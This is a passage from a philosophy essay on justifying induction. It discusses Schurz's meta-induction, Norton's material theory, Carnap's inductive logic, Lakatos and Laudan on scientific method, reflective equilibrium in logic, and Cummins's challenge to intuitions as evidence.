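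Henderson (2023) examined this second step and found no convincing argument that the justification passes from meta-induction to ordinary induction. One difficulty is that the theorem concerns average scores over many rounds, so it gives someone a reason to adopt a strategy, but not obviously a reason to believe its next prediction. Schurz grants that these are different, since the best available method may be barely better than guessing. He adds that people often have to act, and that acting commits them to some probabilities, as when they decide whether to take an umbrella. He thinks they should then adopt the probabilities that meta-induction recommends.

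Tom Sterkenburg, another philosopher, objected that even so, meta-induction justifies relying on induction only for now and only for the next event, not for generalisations. Schurz sees no harm in "for now", because scientific theories also depend on the current evidence. He takes the limit to the next event more seriously, and proposes testing methods on more distant events, including past events that nobody used in designing the methods, such as ice ages.

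Schurz also wants many games in which the same observations come in different orders. If the weighted prediction stays about the same whatever the order, and the group includes a wide enough range of methods, he thinks people can reasonably believe that the order does not matter. That belief is a kind of generalisation. He admits that it does not justify laws meant to hold forever, which he thinks need principles beyond predictive success.

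Schurz excludes "grue" by assuming that all the methods use only qualitative predicates. *The Impact of Meta-Induction* acknowledges Goodman's objection that whether a predicate is qualitative depends on the language, but sets it aside as a separate problem.

For example, suppose there are only two methods, one that projects "green" and one that projects "grue", and both have predicted a thousand emeralds correctly before t. They have equal weight, so the meta-inductivist gives green a probability of one half for the first emerald after t. If the emeralds stay green, the method that projects "green" has about two thirds of the weight after ten more emeralds and 99 percent after sixty. Meta-induction thus recovers quickly from one grue hypothesis, but there is another grue hypothesis for every later date.

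The theorem holds in either vocabulary. If a grue-speaker records grue as 1 and bleen as 0, every prediction p after t becomes 1 − p and every outcome after t switches between 0 and 1, so the scores and weights stay the same. The problem is that experience before t gives no reason to prefer one method over the other, because both have the same record until then.

### Bismuth and wax

John Norton, whose symmetry argument came up earlier, thinks the search for a universal rule of induction is a mistake. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), he compares two inferences. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do. The inferences have the same form, but chemists routinely rely on the first kind and would not trust the second.

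Norton explains the difference by a fact of chemistry: samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. There are a few exceptions, such as sulphur, which has several forms with different melting points. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, and no similar fact covers them. Inferences about salts work like the one about bismuth. After preparing one sample of radium chloride, Marie Curie inferred that the crystals of every other sample would be like it. What chemists had discovered about crystals in the nineteenth century justified her inference.

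Norton argues that nobody can repair the general rule. Restricting it to things that are uniform in the relevant respects does not help, because we can describe those respects only as the ones in which the rule works, unless we mention particular facts about bismuth and wax. If we mention such facts, the rule is no longer universal. He concludes that "All induction is local". A practical advantage of his view is that doubt about an induction becomes doubt about a particular fact, which scientists can investigate.

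According to *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, a fact licenses an induction when it gives us a reason to think that our sample represents the whole population fairly closely, although further evidence could defeat this reason.

Norton's licensing facts resemble Goodman's overhypotheses, but the two are chosen differently. Goodman chose between overhypotheses by the past use of their predicates, while Norton requires licensing facts to be true and supported by evidence.

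### The regress

That evidence seems to raise Hume's problem again. Chemists learned that samples of an element are alike by studying some samples of some elements, which was an induction. On Norton's account, another fact had to justify that induction, and someone had to learn that fact by induction too. *The Impact of Meta-Induction* concludes that Norton's theory leads either to a circle or to an infinite regress.

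Thomas Kelly pointed out in 2010 that the theory can be read in two ways. If a fact licenses an induction whether or not anyone knows it, a person who knows no chemistry and generalises about bismuth on a whim has as good a licence as a chemist. If we must know the fact, we need to explain how we came to know it, which starts the regress.

In 2003 Norton replied that it was unclear how the chain of facts would end, and that it might end harmlessly in facts of experience. He thought a chain of facts less fanciful than a chain of rules, because scientists regularly explain why they accept one fact by citing others. In his 2021 book, he added that if his theory could not stop the regress, it would be no worse off than any other account.

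He has since given a fuller answer in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* (2024), where he argues that licensing facts need not become ever more general, because inductive support in science runs in many directions. Archaeologists, for example, check radiocarbon dates against historical records and historical dates against radiocarbon.

A new science can begin by adopting a licensing fact as a provisional hypothesis, which its defenders must later support independently. In his 2025 précis of *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton compares this to building a stone arch on a wooden frame that the builders remove once the stones hold each other up. In his example, Ptolemy's followers worked out the distances of the planets by assuming that the planets' spheres were packed tightly together, but they never found independent support for this assumption. Copernicus's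 hypothesis that the planets orbit the sun also gave distances, and Newton's mechanics later supported it.

Norton accepts that this network contains circles but thinks they are harmless. On his view, a bad circle would either lead to a contradiction or leave some question undecided, and scientists routinely deal with both by revising a claim or looking for more evidence. Julien Tricard has objected that propositions in a circle cannot support each other unless some of them already have support, and that finite experience cannot support claims of infinite scope without some further principle.

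In a late 2025 reply to reviews of *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton answered that the history of science contains many cases of harmless mutual support, and that provisional hypotheses can serve the same purpose as Tricard's principle. In a further reply to reviewers, accepted by a journal in August 2026, he conceded that no simple proof shows a mature science to be secure, and that one has to check it part by part. He took the long stability of such sciences as strong evidence that they contain no arbitrary elements, since a scientist who found one could earn a great reputation by exposing it.

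This is a plausible account of how scientists support their claims. It is less convincing as an answer to Hume, because a sceptic will ask why past stability is evidence that a science will go on being right. Norton replies that this question assumes a universal rule, and that we should ask about particular inferences instead. But a sceptic can doubt each particular inference without believing in any universal rule.

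Norton's network helps with "grue" up to a point. Goodman could object only that people have seldom projected the predicate, whereas Norton can say which parts of science the grue hypothesis conflicts with, such as the chemistry of chromium or the behaviour of light. But someone could add "in stones examined before t" to each of those parts, and the altered science would fit everything observed so far.

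Norton expects rivalry between sciences to be unstable, because evidence that favours one of them gives it more facts that license further inferences, and so its advantage grows. Before t, no such evidence can favour one of these two over the other.

### What each could say to people who reason differently

The three approaches depend on accepted judgments to different degrees, and this shows in the justification they offer a community that rejects our inductions. Norton has the least to offer, because he would cite facts that the community does not accept. He could reply that his subject is how propositions support each other, whatever anyone believes. In his 2025 replies he distinguishes the logic of induction from the theory of knowledge in this way, and declines to work on the latter. If that is his subject, he and Goodman are partly answering different questions. Yet to find out which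 facts license which inferences, people have to start from the science they accept and revise it piece by piece. This is much like Goodman's mutual adjustment, with facts in place of rules.

Huber can offer a proof to anyone who shares our deductive logic. But a community that expects the next loaf of bread to poison people can accept the proof and keep the expectation, as long as its rule eventually corrects itself.

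Earlier, the counter-inductivist defended his rule with the same kind of argument that people use for induction. He can't do the same with Schurz's theorem, because no counterpart holds for a strategy of following the methods with the worst records. That strategy would do badly in any world where the same methods keep failing. He could add his own rule to the group of methods and lose very little in the long run by letting the scores decide its weight, but its failures with bread would soon count against it. Grue-speakers could accept the theorem and keep score as carefully as we do, and until t their scores would be the same as ours.

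## What the method did to the philosophy of science and of logic

From the 1960s on, philosophers tested axioms of inductive logic, theories of scientific method and whole systems of logic against judgments about particular cases. Goodman influenced some of this work directly, while some of it only resembles his. Philosophers who apply the method to logic cite his pages on rules of inference as their starting point. But Imre Lakatos, who brought a similar test into the philosophy of science, credited Popper. *Formalism, Foundations, and Forecast* calls Goodman a precursor of Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, who studied how science has actually developed, though they could have reached similar views without borrowing from him. Nola and Sankey, in *A Selective Survey of Theories of Scientific Method*, similarly group Popper, Lakatos and reflective equilibrium under the heading "Intuitionism".

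### Carnap's inductive intuition

Goodman and Carnap knew each other's work. Goodman attended Quine's seminars on Carnap as a student, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Goodman's philosophy as continuing and enlarging Carnap's programme. Carnap replied in 1947 to Goodman's paper about the marbles.

Carnap needed reasons for choosing the axioms of his inductive logic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he defended the axioms of probability by appealing to fair bets. Suppose a woman gives both rain and no rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6. She will think 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. To avoid this, her two probabilities have to add up to 1. Carnap later required bets to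 be strictly fair, which also rules out bets that can lose money but can never win any.

Fair betting leaves a lot open. In 1952 Carnap described a whole family of functions for measuring support. If emeralds can have only two colours and s of the n examined so far are green, the probability that the next one is green is

(s + λ/2) ÷ (n + λ)

This is the formula Kemp and colleagues used for bags of marbles, with λ in place of α and one half in place of β. The larger λ is, the more slowly a person learns:

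| λ | Next emerald green, after 2 green ones | After 10 green ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| infinite | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If λ is 0, someone who has seen two green emeralds is certain that the next will be green. He would then pay a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is green. He could lose money on that ticket but never gain any, so strict fairness excludes this function. Strict fairness does not exclude the function in the last row. Someone who ignores all past emeralds and always bets at even odds will never accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. But Carnap had already rejected this function in 1950, because nobody who used it could learn from experience. He rejected it for what it implied about particular cases, which is how Goodman thought people reject rules.

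In "Inductive Logic and Inductive Intuition" (1968), Carnap attributed such judgments to inductive intuition. In passages that Huber quotes, he held that people know what rationality requires through this intuition, just as they recognise valid deductions through deductive intuition. He admitted that this looks like a vicious circle, but thought that whenever we try to clarify what we have in mind, we explain one thing through another and then the second through the first. He called a person who could not tell good inductive steps from bad ones even in the simplest cases "inductively blind", and thought it would be hopeless to argue with such a person about inductive logic, much as it is to argue with Carroll's Tortoise about deduction.

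Carnap thought that questions of rationality are a priori, so that experience has no bearing on them. Goodman started from the inferences people actually make, and his own rule depends on the history of their predictions. A grue-speaker could use Carnap's formula with any λ above 0 and come to expect grue emeralds, and his inductive intuitions might feel as secure to him as ours do to us. So Carnap had to exclude "grue" beforehand by allowing only qualitative predicates.

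Huber objects that Carnap had spent decades denying that anyone can know, without experience, truths that do not hold by meaning alone, yet Carnap's own reasons for the axioms seem to be truths of this kind. Huber also thinks that Carnap changed the question from Hume's problem, why we should form the expectations that induction recommends, to how we should use the phrase "degree of confirmation". The argument about bets does give people a reason to keep their probabilities coherent, since this avoids a sure loss, but it gives them no reason to choose one positive value of λ over another.

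### Explication

Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing a vague concept with an exact one. The new concept should be exact, fruitful, simple and similar to the old one, though it need not be very similar. One of his examples, like one of Goodman's, was the zoologist's concept of fish, which is more fruitful than the everyday concept because it occurs in more general laws.

Goodman's comparison between justifying rules and defining "tree" comes close to Carnap's method of explication. Georg Brun, who helped develop the computer model of reflective equilibrium, argued in 2020 that the two methods are closely related historically and that we should treat them as parts of one method. Carnap describes explication as going in one direction, from clarifying the old concept to proposing a new one. Brun would replace this with Goodman's mutual adjustment, so that a trial definition could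 lead the theorist to change her mind about cases. He also thinks theorists should revise whole systems of concepts together.

An explication is hard to refute with a counterexample. In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier described people whose justified beliefs are true only by luck, and most readers agree that these people lack knowledge. Huber points out that this shows "justified true belief" and "knowledge" differ in meaning, but not that they are too different for the first to explicate the second.

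If Goodman was explicating "justified", the gambler whose bad rule agrees with all the inferences he accepts counts against the proposal but does not refute it. We would still need to know how many such cases are too many. Maher (2010), in *Explication of Inductive Probability*, expects the new concept to serve some of the same purposes as the old one, which is a more useful test. One purpose of calling a rule justified is to decide which predictions to rely on, and a concept that counts the gambler's rule as justified serves that purpose badly.

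### Trying Popper's rule on the planet Mercury

Lakatos edited the volume that included Carnap's 1968 paper, which came out of a 1965 colloquium in London, according to the journal notice *Rudolf Carnap. Inductive logic and inductive intuition* (2014). So he knew about Carnap's appeal to intuition. But in a 1971 essay, reprinted in his collected papers, he described his own test as Popper's theory of science applied to itself.

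Popper thought that a scientist must say in advance which observations would make him give up his theory. He relied on scientists to agree about particular observations, and he rejected theories that contradict the observations they accept. Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, noted that scientists also largely agree about particular achievements, although nobody has found a definition of good science that they all accept. He therefore proposed that we reject a definition of science if it contradicts an accepted "basic value judgment" of the leading scientists. Goodman, similarly, could usually recognise projectibility but not define it.

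Lakatos's main example is Newton's theory, and the planet Mercury shows how the test works. Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that it turns faster than Newton's theory implies. The modern figure for the difference is about 43 seconds of arc per century, or a little over a hundredth of a degree. Nobody explained it until Einstein did in 1915. The test runs as follows:

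1. Popper's rule is to give up a theory when accepted observations contradict it.
2. From 1859, accepted observations contradicted Newton's account of the planets.
3. According to the rule, the physicists who kept Newton's theory for the next 56 years were irrational.
4. Leading scientists regard the Newtonian physics of that time as excellent science, and so did Popper.
5. The rule therefore contradicts an accepted judgment, and it fails.

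For Lakatos, a rule of scientific method fails if following it would mean rejecting work that the best judges approve. It does not fail just because scientists broke it, since people break good rules too. Forrai explains in *Lakatos, Reason and History* that Lakatos is comparing one evaluation with another, not trying to infer what scientists should do from what they did.

Popper could answer that the physicists were entitled to blame some other assumption. In 1846 astronomers had explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by supposing an unknown planet, and then found Neptune. Le Verrier, who had helped predict Neptune, suggested an unknown planet or group of small bodies near the Sun to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found one. Lakatos considers Popper's answer a large retreat, because it lets scientists save a theory by changing something else. He adds that physicists often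 did not even do that, and left the problem for later. It is also hard to see what rule would have helped them, since the supposition about Mercury looked much like the one that had just succeeded.

Popper also held that scientists must reject an inconsistent theory, because every statement follows from a contradiction. In Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom, electrons circle the nucleus without losing energy, but Bohr combined the model with Maxwell's theory of electricity, which implies that circling electrons lose energy and spiral inwards. Lakatos remarks that under Popper's rule nobody would have published Bohr's paper.

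Other accounts of method fail the test too. According to one, scientists derive laws from observations, and people used to say that Newton derived his law of gravitation from Kepler's laws of planetary motion. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that if planets attract each other, as Newton's law implies, they do not move exactly as Kepler's laws require. On another account, scientists replace complicated theories with simpler ones, as Copernicus supposedly did. But historians have found that his system was at least as complex as Ptolemy's.

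Lakatos concluded that any theory of method will clash with some accepted judgment, so a single clash isn't enough to reject one. He instead compared theories of method with each other. According to the website Rational Realm, his standard was to prefer the theory on which more of the history of science is rational. His own theory concerns research programmes, which are series of theories built around a fixed core. A programme is progressive if it keeps predicting new facts that scientists then confirm.

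Forrai mentions that Lakatos changed this theory in a 1976 paper with Elie Zahar. Scientists admire Copernicus, but his programme did not seem progressive by the original standard. Lakatos and Zahar therefore counted a prediction as new if earlier versions of the programme had not explained the fact, even if people already knew it. This is what Goodman meant by amending a rule to keep a judgment we are unwilling to give up. Lakatos also thought that a good theory of method could sometimes overrule scientists. Forrai describes the theory and the scientists as two independent authorities that support each other.

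Lakatos's theory fits history well partly because it rules out so little. A scientist may reasonably stay with a programme that has stopped making progress, provided he admits its poor record. Feyerabend complained that without a time limit such standards were only "verbal ornaments". Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not telling people what to do, and that journals and funders could still turn away the defenders of failing ones. The distinction is reasonable, but a theory that rules out less is less likely to contradict anyone's judgments, so its agreement with them is weaker evidence for it.

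It is also hard to decide whose judgments should count. Forrai observes that scientists are reliable about recent work in their own field but less so about the distant past. For example, most of them think Copernicus's system was better than Ptolemy's, but historians question this. We also need a way to pick out the leading scientists. Choosing them by achievement requires the standards we are trying to test, and choosing them by reputation means deferring to whoever is influential. Feyerabend asked why we should consult scientists rather than astrologers. Forrai thinks Lakatos could only answer that his theory is for people who already value science.

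### Why Laudan changed his mind

In *Progress and its Problems* (1977), the American philosopher Larry Laudan used a test similar to Lakatos's. Sankey (2020), in *Laudan, Intuition and Normative Naturalism*, explains that Laudan, unlike Lakatos, relied on a few episodes about which we have clear intuitions and consulted "scientifically educated persons" rather than the scientific elite. One of Laudan's examples was that by 1800 it was rational to accept Newton's mechanics and reject Aristotle's, so a theory of rationality that implied the opposite would fail.

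Laudan gave up this approach nine years later in *Some problems facing intuitionist meta-methodologies* (1986). Daniel Garber had asked why historical cases should count for more than present or imaginary ones. Laudan agreed with this criticism but thought it did not go far enough. His main complaint was that if the only reason to accept a theory of method is that it fits our intuitions, we cannot use the theory to criticise those intuitions. He also noted that people's intuitions differ and that rival theories may fit all the cases on which people agree.

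Laudan's main complaint is strongest against a test with a fixed list of cases. In Goodman's version, a rule that fits many judgments can give us a reason to drop a judgment that it contradicts. For example, the rule against affirming the consequent gives people who inferred rain from a wet street a reason to drop that inference. But Laudan is right that Goodman's method gives us no way to criticise all our judgments at once. It is an open question whether any method could.

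His point about rival theories applies to any rule of method, because a grue-like version of the rule fits every past episode equally well. An example is "Prefer the theory that solves more problems before t, and fewer afterwards".

In 1987 Laudan proposed that rules of method have the form "If your goal is y, you ought to do x". For example, if we want to know whether a drug works, neither the patients nor their doctors should know who is getting it. This rule depends on the fact that patients' expectations affect how ill they feel and doctors' expectations affect what they notice. We can test by experiment whether trials that hide who is getting the drug give more reliable results. On this view, rules of method are empirical claims about which means lead to which ends, and the history of science provides evidence for them. Huber's comparison of inductive rules with the advice not to smoke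 is very similar.

Laudan now separated the question of whether a method is good from whether past scientists were rational. An astronomer in 1500 who wanted only to calculate where the planets would appear could rationally use a method useless to someone who wanted to know what moves them. So it was a mistake to judge a method by whether it makes past scientists look rational.

People can also argue about the goals. In *Science and Values* (1984), Laudan argued that scientists adjust their theories, methods and goals to each other. They can drop a goal because they find that nothing achieves it, or because nobody could tell whether they had achieved it. This looks like Goodman's mutual adjustment of rules and judgments, but with three elements instead of two.

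The means-end approach still depends on accepted judgments in two ways, one of which concerns induction. To recommend a method because it has worked, we have to expect it to go on working. Laudan acknowledged this in 1987 and proposed as a starting principle that if one method has consistently promoted a goal and its rivals have not, we should assume that it is more likely to do so in future. He defended the principle mainly by saying that nearly all the parties to debates about method already accept it. This is justification by agreement, so Laudan relied on Goodman's kind of argument for his rule of induction.

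The other concerns success. *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims* argues that Laudan needs standards of scientific success, and that he can't support them by experience without relying on intuitions about which examples of science were genuinely successful. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, gave useful predictions for about 1,400 years but was wrong about how the planets move. Whether it was a success depends on what we want from astronomy.

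Laudan could reply that we can ask separately which methods gave good predictions and which revealed how things work, without settling what astronomy is for. This seems a good reply for prediction, because we can check where a planet appeared without any theory of good science. It is less convincing for deeper goals, such as explaining the planets' motion, because we would first have to agree on which past explanations were good.

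Recent work on induction still relies on historical cases. In his replies of 2025 and 2026, Norton cited episodes in which scientific claims supported one another harmlessly. These episodes count in favour of his theory only for readers who already judge that the claims were well supported.

### Logical theories and accepted proofs

Philosophers of logic have been more open about their debt to Goodman. The American philosopher Michael Resnik held that people justify a logical theory by bringing it into reflective equilibrium with their judgments about particular arguments. Martin, in *Reflective Equilibrium in Logic*, quotes him as writing in 1999 that logical intuitions are like moral ones, and that "nothing outside us promotes the convergence of conflicting intuitions". On this view, two careful people could accept different logics without either having made a mistake. In the 2025 simulations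 by Brun and colleagues, starting from different commitments usually led to different equilibria, which fits this view.

Martin thinks logicians do not behave as if Resnik were right. They criticize each other's systems in print and try to answer the criticisms, which would be odd if everyone were entitled to their own equilibrium. They also agree about much of the evidence. For example, some logicians reject the rule that leads from "A or B" and "not A" to B, but they accept that mathematicians rely on such inferences, and so they have worked hard to show how their systems can allow for them.

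Martin and Ole Hjortland have proposed an alternative they call logical predictivism. On this view, logicians build a theory to explain why some arguments are good, derive predictions from it about other arguments, and check those predictions. Martin's example starts from proofs like this one. Suppose n is even, so n = 2k for some whole number k. Then 3n + 2 = 6k + 2 = 2(3k + 1), which is even. So if 3n + 2 is odd, n is odd.

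1. The logician notices that several accepted proofs end with the same step, from "if not B, then not A" to "if A, then B". She guesses that every argument of this form is valid.
2. She proposes a theory to explain why. Every sentence is either true or false, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, and an argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. By this definition, "if not B, then not A" is also false only when A is true and B is false, so the step can never lead from truth to falsehood.
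3. The same theory has consequences for arguments she has not yet considered. The step from "if A, then B" and A to B is valid, and the step from "if A, then B" and B to A is not.
4. She predicts that mathematicians will accept the first kind of step in proofs and reject the second, and looks for examples. Textbooks that list common mistakes are useful for checking what mathematicians reject.

Mathematicians do judge these steps as the theory predicts. This is more impressive than fitting judgments she already had, since the theory could have turned out wrong. The result depends on whose judgments she checks. Her definition of "if" makes "If the moon is made of cheese, two and two make four" true, and most people who are not logicians would reject that sentence. Martin says that logicians consult mathematicians and other reliable reasoners, so a predictivist has to say who is reliable, as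 Stich and Nisbett had to say who the experts are.

Logicians sometimes reject a rule although they have no example of it failing. An argument that the American logicians C. I. Lewis and C. H. Langford published in 1932 shows why:

1. It is raining and it is not raining.
2. So it is raining.
3. So it is raining or the moon is made of cheese.
4. It is also not raining.
5. So the moon is made of cheese.

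Each step follows a rule that looks harmless, but together the steps let us infer anything from a contradiction. Relevant logicians find this unacceptable because they want the premises of a valid argument to have some bearing on its conclusion. They usually reject the rule used in the last step, which leads from "A or B" and "not A" to B. Defenders of textbook logic keep the rule and accept the strange result. Goodman's account allows either choice, but the example shows that people need to judge rules together rather than one by one.

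Martin argues that a workable form of reflective equilibrium for logic would look much like predictivism. The data should be judgments that an inference is acceptable, not that it is valid, since validity is a technical concept that most reasoners lack. Theories should include definitions and general laws as well as rules, and logicians should adjust their theories as a community. Evidence from outside logic, such as theories of truth, should also count, as it does in wide reflective equilibrium.

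He then finds three ways in which logicians depart from reflective equilibrium as Goodman and others described it:

- Some judgments are not open to revision. From the sixteenth century on, logicians knew that Aristotle's logic could not account for many of Euclid's proofs. They never treated this as a reason to doubt the proofs.
- Logicians want explanations as well as agreement. Two theories can count exactly the same arguments as valid, and logicians will still argue about which one explains better why they are valid.
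- It can be reasonable to accept a theory that clashes with the data. Textbook logic seems to conflict with plausible principles about truth, because of sentences such as "This sentence is false". Many logicians keep it anyway, since every known alternative seems worse.

Defenders of reflective equilibrium can respond to Martin by denying that logic has these features, but they then need another detailed account of how logicians work. If they accept the features, their method may be hard to distinguish from predictivism.

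I think the difficulty is smaller for judgments that are not open to revision. Goodman wrote that people reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. His description still fits if they would always rather amend the rule than give up Euclid. The wish for explanation is harder to find in Goodman's few sentences, although later versions of the method include virtues such as simplicity and scope. The clash with the data is the most serious of the three. If agreement is the only justification a theory needs, a logician who knows that her theory and her judgments disagree has not justified either. Yet it seems reasonable for her to keep the best theory available. A defender could treat equilibrium as an ideal and say that being closer to it is better, but this gives up part of what Goodman wrote.

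In 2019 the philosopher Jack Woods raised a different objection, that comparing whole systems of logic can go wrong because the comparison itself requires a logic. Each of two logics might be better by the other's standards, so anyone who switched would then have a reason to switch back. Repairing one principle at a time avoids this, but Woods argued that reflective equilibrium, the best-known way of doing so, has deep problems of its own when applied to logic.

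Mutual adjustment begins when a rule contradicts a judgment. But some logicians think that a few contradictions are true, and they might keep both the rule and the judgment where others would have to give one up. So whether anything needs adjusting can depend on the logic we are trying to choose. Haack's argument about justifying deduction raises a similar worry. Martin sets the problem aside because predictivism has it too, which is fair when comparing the two but leaves the problem unsolved for both.

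Woods suggested that logicians may use reflective equilibrium to find their first principles and then compare developed theories in some other way. Martin thinks the method's role would then be too small for it to give a complete account of logic. The first principles also do not stay fixed. Relevant logicians found the principle "If A, then if A then A" plausible in itself. When they added it to one of their systems, they could prove conditionals whose two parts had nothing in common, which they had set out to avoid.

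### Checking intuitions

Some critics doubt that judgments about cases can serve as evidence at all. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, which cites Goodman, regards the method as ordinary scientific practice under a new name, since scientists also adjust theories to observations and sometimes dismiss an observation that conflicts with a good theory. He thinks the method gets its authority from this resemblance. But scientists can check their instruments. When Galileo's opponents suspected that his telescope had produced the mountains he saw on the moon, the right response was to point it at something whose size and shape people already knew.

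Cummins thinks philosophers have no such check for intuitions. It would require access to the subject that doesn't come from intuition or any other unchecked source, and the only candidate he finds is a well-developed theory of the subject. But once we have a theory that good, we can use it to answer our questions and don't need the intuitions. He suspects that philosophers' intuitions come from theories they hold without noticing, and that those theories are probably inaccurate.

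Irikefe, in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, replies that this standard would also count against eyesight. An optician tests a patient's eyes with a chart, but she has to see the chart herself, and so did anyone who tested her eyes. At some point we have to trust eyesight that nobody has checked in the way Cummins demands, and hardly anyone concludes from this that we know nothing by sight.

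Even Galileo's check was less complete than Cummins suggests. Irikefe cites the philosopher Edouard Machery, who notes that Galileo could test his telescope on towers but not on the mountains of the moon. An opponent could have said that the telescope was accurate on earth but misleading about the sky, and this would have fitted every test on earth. This claim works like "grue". To dismiss it, we have to judge that accuracy on earth is a good sign of accuracy elsewhere, so checking an instrument also depends on an induction that we accept.

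Some intuitions about inductive rules are fairly easy to check. A gambler who feels that red is due after ten blacks expects red to come up more often than usual, and we can compare this with casino records. His intuition is wrong, which is a good reason not to use it as evidence for a rule. The same check does not help us choose between "green" and "grue", which fit the observations equally well until t.

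Many defenders of reflective equilibrium answer that there is nothing else to use. Lewis, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that intuitions are "simply opinions". He thought that philosophical theories are opinions too, and that a philosopher's job is to bring them all into equilibrium. If intuitions are opinions, there is no special instrument to check, and we have to begin with the opinions we have. T. M. Scanlon wrote in 2002 that reflective equilibrium is the only defensible method and that the apparent alternatives are illusory. Anyone who offers an alternative has to give reasons for it, and we can assess those reasons only by using judgments we already accept. Cummins himself relies on such a judgment when he expects his readers to agree that Galileo's check was the right response.

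This answer works against anyone who wants to replace judgments about cases with something else, but it doesn't show that the judgments are reliable. Having nothing else to rely on is a good reason to use them, but no reason to believe they are correct. Philosophers can sometimes discover mistakes when judgments that seemed secure conflict with each other or with what happens. Logicians changed the old rule about "all" and "some" after a conflict of this kind. But a set of judgments that never leads to such a conflict could still be wrong, and the method would not reveal it.
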